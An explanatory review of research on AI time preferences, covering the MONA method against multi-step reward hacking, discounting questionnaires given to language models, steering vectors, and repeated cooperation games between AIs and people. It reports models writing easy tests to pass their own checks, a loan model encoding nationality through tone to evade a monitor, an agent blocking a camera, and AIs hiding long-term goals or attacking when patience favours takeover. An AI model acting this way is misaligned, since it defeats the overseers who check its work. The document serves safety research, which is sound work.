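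Researchers also need to know why a model seeks reward. It might value a high score for its own sake or as a means to something later. According to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the reward seeking seen so far is probably mostly of the first kind. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, test for reward seeking by giving a model contrasting beliefs about what its grader rewards. If the model's behaviour changes with the belief, this is evidence that it is trying to please the grader. But a model that wants only today's score and a model with a plan for next year might respond to this test in the same way, so detecting reward seeking doesn't reveal a model's horizon.

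### How MONA separates short-sighted training from foresight

Some researchers want to make training short-sighted on purpose. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, a Google DeepMind method for preventing multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers would not want. In a multi-step hack, an early action sets up a later one that collects the reward.

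An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to maximise the return. A MONA agent learns to maximise the reward for the current step only, which has two parts:

r = rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The objective is myopic, with γ = 0, but the agent can still learn to make preparations if the overseer sees their value. The overseer, which may be a person, a program or another AI, has to judge the action before its consequences are known.

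Farquhar and colleagues proved that under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current state and the two parts of its current reward. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now or by hacking the reward in a single step. In a coding task, for example, it might write a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers.

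The experiments compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods used the same rewards, but they differed in whether training credited earlier actions for later rewards.

In the first environment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. An AI grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. The model's second reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

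In the second environment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve the loan, using only the rewritten version. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that got round the monitor by changing its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, then used the tone to decide. The MONA model did about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

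The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. Each box earned 1 point, and each step subtracted 0.01. A camera ended the episode when it detected the first box going in, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then score twice. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent put one box in the hole as intended. With a long horizon, it learned to block the camera.

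Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports figures for a neural-network version of this test. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 percent of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7 percent, whereas the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent. These figures come from data the original team released, so they are not an independent replication. Heath reproduced a simpler version of the experiment but did not repeat the full neural-network training.

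### The overseer's limits and the cost in performance

The MONA agent in Camera Dropbox had an overseer that knew the value of every action. Heath replaced this overseer with two classifiers that estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour or to cheating, and rewarded the agent with the difference between the two estimates. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Its training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might have made it more useful, or taught it to cheat by blocking the camera.

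Farquhar and colleagues had found more encouraging results when they added random errors to a perfect overseer's approval. With these errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even when they were large there was a horizon at which it did well without cheating. Random errors are a mild test, though, because a real overseer may make the same mistake every time, and the agent can learn to exploit it.

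An overseer that looks at results can bring the original problem back. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval of each rewritten application on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made. The model in training learned to influence the copy through the tone of its text, and nationality affected the decisions again. The researchers describe a range of overseers, from one that approves only steps it would use in its own plan to one that waits for the real outcome and scores every step by it, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

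MONA may also reduce performance, because an agent can't learn a good plan from approval if the overseer doesn't see why the plan is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game of the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer who shared their initial opinion would have trained AlphaGo not to play it.

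The loss in performance depends on the overseer. If the overseer's approval accurately reflects the value of taking an action and then following an expert's strategy, a perfectly trained MONA agent will do at least as well as that expert. If it reflects the value of then following the best possible strategy, the agent will do as well as any agent can. But few overseers of real projects could give such accurate approval. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people might not understand. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could usually detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

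Developers can choose a compromise in which the agent optimises the next few steps and relies on approval for everything after them. A longer horizon usually makes the agent more capable but also gives it more opportunity for multi-step hacks. The length of each step matters too, because a myopic agent could do a great deal of damage in a single step if that step is a week of unsupervised work.

### Whether far-sighted approval teaches far-sighted goals

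MONA is meant to produce agents that prepare for the future, so training with a one-step horizon needn't make an agent look impatient. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite as a critic of myopic optimisation, argued in 2020 that training an agent on far-sighted approval can encourage the same long-term reasoning, and the same dangerous plans, as training it on long-term results.

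Part of his argument is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the approval that an agent gets for action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Now give a second, far-sighted agent this reward instead:

R = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

The last term is the discounted approval for the best action a′ available in the next situation. If the second agent acts as well as possible from then on, the total value of taking action a is R + γ max M(s′, a′), which equals M(s, a). Both agents therefore have the same best action in every situation. The same reasoning about consequences would serve both, even though the first needs only the approval for its next action and the second adds up rewards over the long term.

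A manager might rate each of an AI's decisions by its likely effect on profit in five years. The AI can get high ratings by working out that effect itself, and it might come to care about profit in five years. It would then have a long-term goal even though its training discount factor is zero.

Ngo also doubted that approval prevents manipulation. He imagined an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill the book with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and a detailed enough prediction would contain the propaganda. If the overseer can't predict the later paragraphs well enough to be influenced by them, it may also be unable to tell whether the first paragraph begins a good novel.

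Defenders of myopic training reply that rewarding results and rewarding approval fail in different ways. If a reward for results contains a mistake, an agent can search for any sequence of actions that exploits it, including ones no person would have thought of. With approval, each action has to look good to the overseer before the results are known, so an AI trying to take over a company would need approval for each suspicious step. Ngo answered that an overseer who could recognise those steps could also penalise them in ordinary reinforcement learning.

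The loan experiment counts against that answer. Both models faced the same monitor and the same penalties, but only the one with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to get round them. The overseer didn't have to recognise the trick, because a model with a one-step horizon gained nothing from hiding information for its next step. The mathematical equivalence doesn't contradict this result, because it requires replacing the usual reward with the specially constructed R and assumes that the agent can't tamper with the ratings. But the experiment had only two steps, and the trick returned when approval depended on outcomes. Ngo's concern therefore remains serious for long projects, where an overseer may need to see some of a decision's effects before judging it.

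The reply defends MONA as a way to prevent multi-step reward hacking. It doesn't show that the method produces agents without long-term goals, and Farquhar and colleagues don't claim this. They accept that a model might pursue a multi-step hack for reasons from elsewhere in its training, such as a character its developers have given it. Carlsmith likewise thinks that short episodes with far-sighted evaluation could produce goals that extend beyond the episode. If the evaluator is good enough, an AI that directly pursues long-term profit may score as well as one that tries to work out what the evaluator wants, or better, because it doesn't spend effort on guessing.

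A myopic objective could instead produce an AI that cares only about its score for the current action. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls this a "return-on-the-action seeker". It could be as useful as an AI that wants a high score for the whole episode, but it might be less likely to attempt a takeover, because it has no reason to prepare for even the next step. If developers could reliably produce such an AI, it would do far-sighted work without having long-term goals.

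Such a narrow goal might not last once the AI is in use. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) considers an AI that has learned to seek reward but now works where no one is giving any. Its old goal might make little sense there, and it might reflect on what to pursue instead, with unpredictable results. It might also pick up a more ambitious goal by chance or from an especially ambitious assignment. Such a goal might need to arise only once, since one copy of the AI could pass it to others through stored memories or shared text. The AI could then be patient even though every training episode was short.

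## What tests show about the patience of language models

Training objectives don't determine how patient a language model will be, so researchers have tried to measure patience in trained models. Most use a method from psychology and economics, in which people choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. A single choice reveals little, so researchers use a series of them to narrow down how steeply someone discounts later rewards.

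### How researchers fit a discount rate

One common version is a questionnaire of 27 choices that the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues published in 1999. One question offers $31 today or $85 in seven days. Under the hyperbolic formula, with V as the sum today and A as the sum after D days, a person is indifferent between these two options if

k = (A/V − 1)/D = (85/31 − 1)/7 ≈ 0.25 per day

Someone waits for the $85 if their k is below 0.25 and takes the $31 if it is higher. The other questions have different thresholds. To score the answers, researchers try a range of values of k and keep the one that correctly predicts the most choices. The consistency score is the share of choices it predicts correctly.

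Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the questionnaire to two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and to one Gemini and one Claude model. They told the Qwen models to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances.

| Who answered | k per day | Consistency | Value today of $100 in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini, Claude | 0.0016 | 93% | $86 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% | $80 |
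| People in Kirby's control group | 0.013 | 96% | $43 |
| People in treatment for heroin use | 0.025 | 94% | $29 |

All the models had a k below 0.005. Even at 0.005, $100 in 100 days would be worth 100/1.5, or about $67 today, compared with 100/2.3, or about $43, at the control group's rate. But the models were patient only by comparison with these people. If the formula holds for longer delays, an agent with k = 0.0016 would take $100 today over $150 in a year, which is impatient by a bank's standards.

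An earlier study, *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024), found the opposite. It offered models sums of up to $1,000 after delays of one month to 50 years, and every model discounted more steeply than people do. The two studies used different models, sums and delays, so the difference in results might come from the models or from the test.

*EconEvals* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison because it asked different models the same questions, with delays from one month to five years. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's choices implied a lower annual interest rate than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and fit that rate more consistently. This suggests that newer models may answer more patiently, but a model could also give more patient answers because it knows more about finance. If banks pay 4 percent, a good financial adviser will recommend waiting a year for any gain well above that, even if the adviser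 is impatient.

### How stable the answers are

Rios-Sialer and colleagues checked their result with a finer method. For each of the 27 questions, they kept the immediate reward and the delay fixed and varied the later reward, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the amount at which the model switched its choice. Qwen3-4B had a switching point on 26 questions, with a median k of 0.018. It had looked five times as patient as people on the questionnaire, but now looked less patient than people. Its mean k was 0.076, at which $100 in 100 days is worth about $12 today instead of $80. For Qwen3-8B, the search found a switching point on only 8 questions.

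Asking the models to reason aloud before answering changed the results again, in different directions. Qwen3-4B chose immediate money so often that it switched on only 10 questions. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, and when offered a smaller delayed reward, it had cited inflation as a reason not to wait. Qwen3-8B switched on 12 questions instead of 8, so its choices responded to the size of the reward somewhat more often.

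The reasoning also didn't always match the choice. In one case, Qwen3-4B wrote "I would prefer $14 today", explained why, and then chose to wait. It also gave almost the same argument for taking $47 immediately whether the later reward was $924 or $925, but it took the $47 in the first case and chose to wait in the second.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models show orderly discounting at all. They offered pairs of rewards with delays of up to 180 days and fitted the chance of choosing the later one:

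P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)

Here, d is the extra delay, r is the premium (the percentage by which the later reward is larger), and σ converts the total into a probability. An orderly discounter has a negative b₁ and a positive b₂, so it needs a larger premium to accept a longer wait. According to the fitted curves, Qwen3-4B needed a smaller premium for a longer wait when it reasoned before answering. Most of the other models, from the Llama and Olmo families, also did not show the expected pattern. Qwen3-8B showed it most clearly, with or without reasoning, although its discounting was weak over short delays.

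A fitted k can make a model's choices look more orderly than they are, because the scoring method always produces a number. A high consistency score doesn't prove that the model weighed the delay either. A model that always chose the larger sum would get a very low k and perfect consistency, even if it ignored every date.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models' choices between money now and money later fitted a hyperbolic curve better than smaller models' did. The researchers had models choose between $1,000 now and various sums after one to 60 months, and worked out how large the later sum had to be for each model to choose it. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. These results don't contradict those of Tak and colleagues, who mostly tested small models, because the main analysis in *Utility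 Engineering* left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

A hyperbolic curve can describe a patient or an impatient agent, depending on the discount parameter k. With k = 0.01 per month, a reward five years away keeps 63 percent of its value, and with k = 1 it keeps less than 2 percent. Mazeika and colleagues took the hyperbolic pattern as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape alone doesn't show whether an agent cares enough about the next decade to plan for it.

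### Deadlines and the order of the options

Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran their deadline test on 30 models. In the test, a model chooses between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Each model answered 960 versions, which varied the deadline, the larger sum, the wording and the order of the options. When the deadline was one, two or five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time.

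Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B that answers without reasoning first, chose the ten-year option 47 to 53 percent of the time under these deadlines. The split was nearly even because the model mostly chose whichever option came first. When the researchers swapped the order, it chose the same option in no more than 6 percent of pairs. The original Qwen3-4B was less sensitive to order at the longer deadlines but more often wrong, and chose the impossible option 82 percent of the time with a two-year deadline.

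Several leading models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose correctly 95 to 100 percent of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspected that the Claude models were following a crude rule, "choose the short-term option for any deadline under ten years", because their choices changed abruptly at ten years. That criticism seems too harsh, because the larger sum arrived after exactly ten years, so a model that understood the question would also switch there. Changing the delivery date would distinguish the two explanations. If the larger sum arrived after seven years, a model that understood the question would switch at seven, while a model following the rule would still switch at ten.

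With no deadline, a model with no stable preference could look moderately patient because its choice depended on the order of the options. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year option 62 percent of the time overall, but 100 percent of the time when that option came second and 23 percent when it came first. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it more than 90 percent of the time in either order, and GPT-5.4 did so more than 80 percent of the time.

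Even these stable choices are weak evidence of patience, because the ten-year option was a very good investment. Turning $20,000 after six months into $100,000 after ten years requires a return of about 18 percent a year, and reaching $500,000 requires 40 percent. An adviser who expected ordinary investments to earn much less would recommend waiting. GPT-5.4's answers fit this explanation. It chose the later option 62.5 percent of the time when it paid $100,000 and every time when it paid $300,000 or more. Most other models' choices hardly changed with the amount.

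### How far a prompt can change a model's patience

If a model had a fixed level of patience, telling it to care more about the future might have little effect. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such instructions changed the choices of 12 models. Each of eight questions offered 20 cents in four weeks or a sum in one week, which fell from 20 cents to 13 over the course of the questions. Each model reported the first question at which it would wait for the later payment. The researchers used these answers to infer the model's discount factor, and compared the results when they told it to be future-oriented and when they told it to be present-oriented.

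The largest difference the test could measure was 0.33, between discount factors of 0.95 and 0.62. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both trained to reason before answering, came close to that maximum. The other models did not. GPT-4o even discounted more steeply when told to be future-oriented. A small effect from prompting didn't always mean that a model had firm preferences. Grok-3 gave the same answer under every prompt, but the smaller Llama model's answers varied widely even when the question stayed the same.

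DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also changed their choices to suit a role. They preferred to receive money later when answering as a finance minister, and sooner when answering as a person living through a national disaster. When told to answer as an AI, they were fairly patient. This could reflect the models' own disposition, but it could equally reflect an association between AIs and patience in human writing, like the one between finance ministers and prudence.

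The sums and delays in this test also make it a poor guide to long-term patience. Waiting three weeks for 20 cents instead of taking 19 shows only that the delay reduces the value by less than 5 percent, which is consistent with an annual discount factor as low as 0.41. An agent with an annual discount factor of 0.5 would therefore give the same answers as one with a factor of 0.99, although their effective horizons are two years and 100 years.

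### Finding and changing time preference inside a model

Besides asking a model questions, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that chose by position under a deadline.

One of their methods, activation patching, uses two prompts that differ in a single respect. In one pair, the difference was a sentence that set an eight-month deadline. The model chose $20,000 in six months when the prompt included that sentence and $500,000 in ten years when it didn't. The researchers copied activations from one run into the other, one part of the network at a time. If copying a part changed the answer, that part carried information that affected the choice.

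Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35 of the model's 36 layers. This is only a rough location, since it covers about half the network. The attention component of layer 24, which combines information from different parts of the text, had one of the strongest effects. The same layers also carried information about an unrelated property, the reliability of a chain of reasoning.

Much of this evidence concerns how the model handles a deadline rather than how much it values later rewards. The researchers tried to separate the two by comparing ten pairs of prompts with no deadline. The effects were weaker and mostly confined to attention in layers 21 and 22. If the model has something like a default patience, those layers are a better place to look for it, but ten pairs is a small sample.

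The team then tried to change the model's preferences directly. They took 300 pairs of answers, each with one long-term and one immediate answer, and subtracted the average activations for the immediate answers from those for the long-term ones. The difference is called a steering vector. Adding a multiple of it to the model's activations as it runs should push the model towards long-term answers, and subtracting it should push the model towards immediate ones.

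At the best setting, in layer 22, steering multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. The researchers scored each of 20 test prompts by subtracting the immediate answer's average log-probability per token from the long-term answer's. Steering raised the mean score by 1.22, from 0.17 to 1.39, and e^1.22 is about 3.4. Because this figure is a per-token average, it doesn't mean that the model chose the long-term option 3.4 times as often. Slightly stronger steering made the model's writing worse.

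Steering also changed the model's free writing: it wrote about urgent problems when steered towards the immediate, and about strategy when steered the other way. This shows that the vector affects how readily the model produces long-term answers. The experiment didn't test whether the vector would make an agent give up something it is trying to obtain now for more of it later. It also didn't test whether steering changes k, since the researchers had fitted k to other models.

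### What the choices measure

In all these discounting tests, the money was hypothetical. A person who chooses $85 next week can imagine spending it, but a language model has no bank account and usually no memory of the conversation by then. In one case published by Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-4B was offered $20 or $30 with no delay. It reasoned that it could not receive money and that "Indifferent" was probably the right answer, but then chose the $30.

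The models may also recognise the experiment. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked DeepSeek's model to explain its answer, its reply identified the questions as a classic test of discounting, cited research on hyperbolic discounting, and described the answer as a simulation of what a person would probably choose. Alibaba's model gave a similar explanation. If these explanations are accurate, the hyperbolic curves in such tests may come partly from the models' knowledge of research on people.

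A model's account of its own answer is weak evidence of role-play, though, particularly since Qwen3-4B sometimes argued for one option and chose the other. The effects of assigned roles are better evidence. Rios-Sialer and colleagues told the Qwen models to answer as a person in treatment for heroin use, and k on the standard questionnaire rose by about 60 percent. It is also higher among real patients. But when Qwen3-8B reasoned aloud in this role, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions. It wrote about building self-control, and once chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. It seems to have drawn on stories of recovery, in which patience is a virtue.

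An AI that advises people or acts for them should apply its client's patience, which is another reason its answers may not reflect its own goals. For example, a good pension adviser would recommend saving even if the adviser had no interest in the future. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) makes a similar distinction in an experiment where AI agents bargain as buyer and seller. The prompt gives each agent a discount factor to apply between rounds, which the researchers call strategic patience. They separate this from economic patience, the rate at which the agent's client discounts real time. The two can differ greatly because a round of bargaining between AI agents takes seconds, while the business decision it serves may have to wait for human review.

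These tests are still useful for learning what advice a model will give and how easily a prompt can change it, which is what many of them are for. They are much less useful for predicting whether a misaligned AI would wait years for an opportunity to take control. Such an AI might care about something other than money, and it could answer a questionnaire as a sensible adviser would while pursuing a long-term goal of its own. The k of 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B describes how the model answers when playing a 35-year-old with a steady job, so it would be a mistake to convert it into a δ for the model itself.

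### What a better test would need

A better test would give an agent something to gain or lose in the task it is actually doing. Suppose an agent has ten tasks and loses a point for each command it runs. On the first task, it can run five extra commands to build a tool that will save one command on each of the other nine. If it discounts by δ per task, the tool is worth building when

δ + δ² + … + δ⁹ > 5

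which requires a δ above about 0.88. By changing the cost of the tool and seeing when the agent stops building it, researchers could estimate δ from costs the agent really bears.

Researchers would also have to rule out other reasons for not building the tool. An agent might not see that the tool would help, so they should ask it in separate runs to predict the savings. It might doubt that the later tasks will happen, so they should vary that probability and state it clearly. They should also change the order and wording of the options, since these changes alone reversed some models' answers. They should run the same tasks at different speeds to test whether the agent discounts by steps, by tasks or by hours.

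A test with ten tasks in one episode would measure patience only up to the end of that episode. To look for a goal that extends beyond the episode, researchers could make each task a separate session and tell the agent that only its score on the current task counts. An agent that still sacrificed some of that score to build the tool would be giving up reward now for a benefit after the episode. It might do so only because it expects users to appreciate the tool, so researchers should compare later sessions that help the user but not the agent's apparent goal with sessions that do the reverse.

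An agent that recognised the test could still hide a long-term goal by not building the tool. Examining its activations might help if an activation pattern that researchers found using questions about money also predicted how much agents invest in real tasks, and if changing the pattern changed the investment. Researchers could first try the whole procedure on models trained to have goals with known time horizons, some limited to one session and others extending beyond it. If they couldn't distinguish those models using the test, its results for a model with unknown goals would mean little.

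## How patience supports cooperation

An agent that expects to deal with the same partner again has a selfish reason to treat that partner well, because if it cheats now, it may lose the benefits of later dealings. The more patient the agent is, the more weight it gives those benefits. Game theorists call this influence the shadow of the future, and they usually study it with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players play the game many times.

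### The threshold for cooperation

In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player's payoff depends on both choices, and a common set of values is:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Repetition lets each player punish the other for defecting. The harshest punishment is "grim trigger", in which a player cooperates until its partner defects once and then defects in every later round.

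Suppose an agent with discount factor δ faces a partner who plays this way. If it always cooperates, it earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1−δ). If it defects now, it earns T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. An agent with δ = 0.9 gets 30 from cooperating and 14 from defecting, so it cooperates. With δ = 0.25, it gets 4 from cooperating and about 5.3 from defecting, so it defects. A bigger temptation T raises the threshold, and a harsher punishment (a lower P) reduces it.

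If the game might stop after any round, the agent also multiplies δ by the probability of another round. An agent with δ = 0.9 and an even chance of another round has a combined factor of 0.45, just below the threshold. So even a very patient agent may cheat a partner it doubts it will meet again.

### What the threshold assumes

The victim has to survive the defection, notice it and retaliate. Suppose the partner retaliates permanently with probability q and otherwise carries on cooperating. The condition becomes

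δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + q(R − P))

If the partner retaliates half the time, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. As the chance of retaliation, q, approaches zero, the threshold approaches 1, where no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation. An AI that could permanently disable its victim would face no retaliation, and in such games patience can favour attack.

The players also must not know when the game will end. If both know that round ten is the last, neither risks losing later cooperation by defecting in it, so both defect. Nothing they do in round nine can then change round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters avoid this by letting chance decide after each round whether the game continues.

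Even when an agent is patient enough, cooperation may never start. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, prove that in a wide range of games a high enough continuation probability makes cooperation an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. But they also point out that permanent defection by everyone remains an equilibrium. An agent may be unsure which of the two its partner is playing. If it thinks grim trigger and permanent defection equally likely, then starting with grim trigger itself is the better choice only when

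δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S)

With the payoffs above, the patience required is 0.6 instead of 0.5. The agent needs the extra patience to justify cooperating when its partner might never do so.

### How people respond to the chance of another round

In 2005 the economist Pedro Dal Bó tested whether people respond to the prospect of future rounds or simply cooperate more in longer games. In some of his games, chance decided after each round whether to continue. Others had a known, fixed length equal to the average length of the random ones. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reports his results and repeats the design with six language models. The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative.

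| Average rounds (chance of another) | People, random end | People, known end | Models, random end | Models, known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0%) | 9 | 10 | 33 | 16 |
| 2 (50%) | 27 | 10 | 38 | 21 |
| 4 (75%) | 38 | 21 | 38 | 24 |

In games that lasted two rounds on average, people cooperated nearly three times as often when the end was random as when it was known. Since the average length was the same, the prospect of another round must have made the difference. Yet even with a 75 percent chance of another round, people defected more often than they cooperated.

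Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette pooled many such experiments in a 2018 survey. They found more cooperation when the payoffs and continuation probability made it an equilibrium, but cooperation was common only when it was also a good bet for someone unsure what the other player would do. This fits the stricter threshold better than the simple one. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) review the field in *Playing Against the Machine* and report that people's strategies come to resemble grim trigger or tit-for-tat, in which a player copies its partner's last move.

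### How language models respond

The six models cooperated more when the game ended at random, but the probability of another round hardly affected how often they cooperated. With the payoffs that Zheng and colleagues gave them, the threshold for sustaining cooperation was (100 − 65)/(100 − 35), or 0.54. The models' average cooperation rate was 38 percent both at a continuation probability of 0.5, just below the threshold, and at 0.75, well above it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always cooperated when the random-end prompt gave a zero chance of another round, but only 37.5 percent of the time when the prompt announced a single round. The incentives were identical, so it was responding to the wording. DeepSeek-R1 made the opposite mistake and almost never cooperated, even at 0.75.

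In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) found one model that did respond to the odds of a match ending. They ran tournaments with 24 players, including language models and simple programs such as tit-for-tat, and gave successful strategies more copies after each of five phases. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the threshold was 0.5. Every prompt stated the chance that the match would end after that round.

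| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's cooperation fell modestly while the odds stayed above the threshold and collapsed once they dropped below it. GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the tournament where it had the least reason to, and it was eliminated by the third phase.

The 2 percent figure probably overstates how strongly Gemini reacted to the odds of the match ending. By the fourth phase of that tournament, Gemini filled 17 of the 24 places, and the other seven players were programs that always open with a defection. Gemini therefore had few cooperative partners, and a model that copied its partners' moves would have defected too. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each condition only once. Gemini's written reasoning is better evidence, since it often mentioned the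 chance of the match ending as a reason for its choice.

Newer models show a similar mixture. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, models including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected in single games. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, they averaged 0.07. Repeating the games with an 80 percent chance of another round raised the average to 0.59, and the models mostly justified their choices by self-interest. Varying the chance between 70 and 90 percent made no difference to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers tested only chances above the 50 percent threshold set by the payoffs, which makes this result less surprising.

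The same models did much worse when they met a new partner each round, even though they could see how that partner had behaved before. Their average payoff was between 0.23 and 0.32, and they cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) had models play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, either with one fixed partner or with an opponent they were told would change. In both settings, every model's cooperation rate differed from that of people in an earlier experiment.

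*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) stated a discount factor in the prompt instead of a chance that the game would continue. The models played a donation game, in which one player gives up some of its own payoff to benefit another. As the stated factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 0.99, most models cooperated more, and models trained to reason showed the clearest increase. These models could work out what a patient agent should do, but the experiment didn't measure how patient they are when the prompt doesn't give a discount factor.

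Some models defect even when the future should matter a great deal. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared small open models before and after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that evaluators prefer. In one game, each of three players could pay a cost c to give a benefit b to each of the other two. If players respond to defection by never cooperating again, cooperation is sustainable when the chance of another round is at least c/2b, which was between 0.42 and 0.91 in the versions of the game tested. The prompt gave a 99 percent chance of another round, so cooperation was sustainable in every version. But after full post-training, the models cooperated in only about 9 to 12 percent of their decisions. Before post-training, they cooperated about 54 percent of the time however large the benefit was, which suggests indifference to the payoffs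 more than foresight.

A known final round helps distinguish models that cooperate for later gains from models that cooperate for other reasons. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in ten-round games, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 percent of first rounds and stayed above 54 percent through round nine, then never cooperated in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 started near 100 percent and still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 percent typically for people. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 percent of the time in every round.

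Gemini 3 Pro behaved as though cooperation were worthwhile only while there were later rounds to benefit from. It didn't defect from the first round, as reasoning backward from a known end would recommend, but it had good reason to cooperate early if its partners would keep cooperating until late in the game. Claude cooperated even in the last round, when it had no future rounds to gain from. Affonso suggests that these models may value cooperation for its own sake, but he doesn't rule out that they failed to reason backward from the end. The distinction matters because a misaligned AI that cooperates only for later rewards has a reason to stop as soon as it believes the relationship is about to end.

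Anwar and Georgalos studied cooperation between people and an AI directly. They had 234 people play repeated games, most of them against GPT-5.2, with an 80 percent chance of another round. That chance was above the threshold set by the payoffs (37, 30, 17 and 0), which is 0.35, or 0.65 for someone who thinks the partner is as likely to defect permanently as to cooperate. People cooperated in 49 percent of rounds when they couldn't talk to the AI, and in 84 percent when they could chat before the first round. The payoffs and the chance of another round were the same in both cases, so patience alone was not enough to make many of them cooperate.

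GPT-5.2 cooperated on its first move in at least nine out of ten games, and when cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first. People kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. If an AI expected humans to retaliate half the time, the example with a threshold of 0.5 would again require a discount factor of 0.67.

### A model of trade between humans and AIs

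Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply this reasoning to conflict between humanity and misaligned AIs as capable as people. They start from a single prisoner's dilemma with very high stakes. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Whatever the other does, each side does better by attacking, so Salib and Goldstein expect war by default.

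Salib and Goldstein propose that the law let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A treaty against attacking wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary deals between people and AIs, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing power. Without that enforcement, each deal would be a small prisoner's dilemma, in which a buyer could take the goods and not pay. When a court can award damages, a party that breaks a contract ends up with a payoff of 2, less than the 3 each party gets if both keep it.

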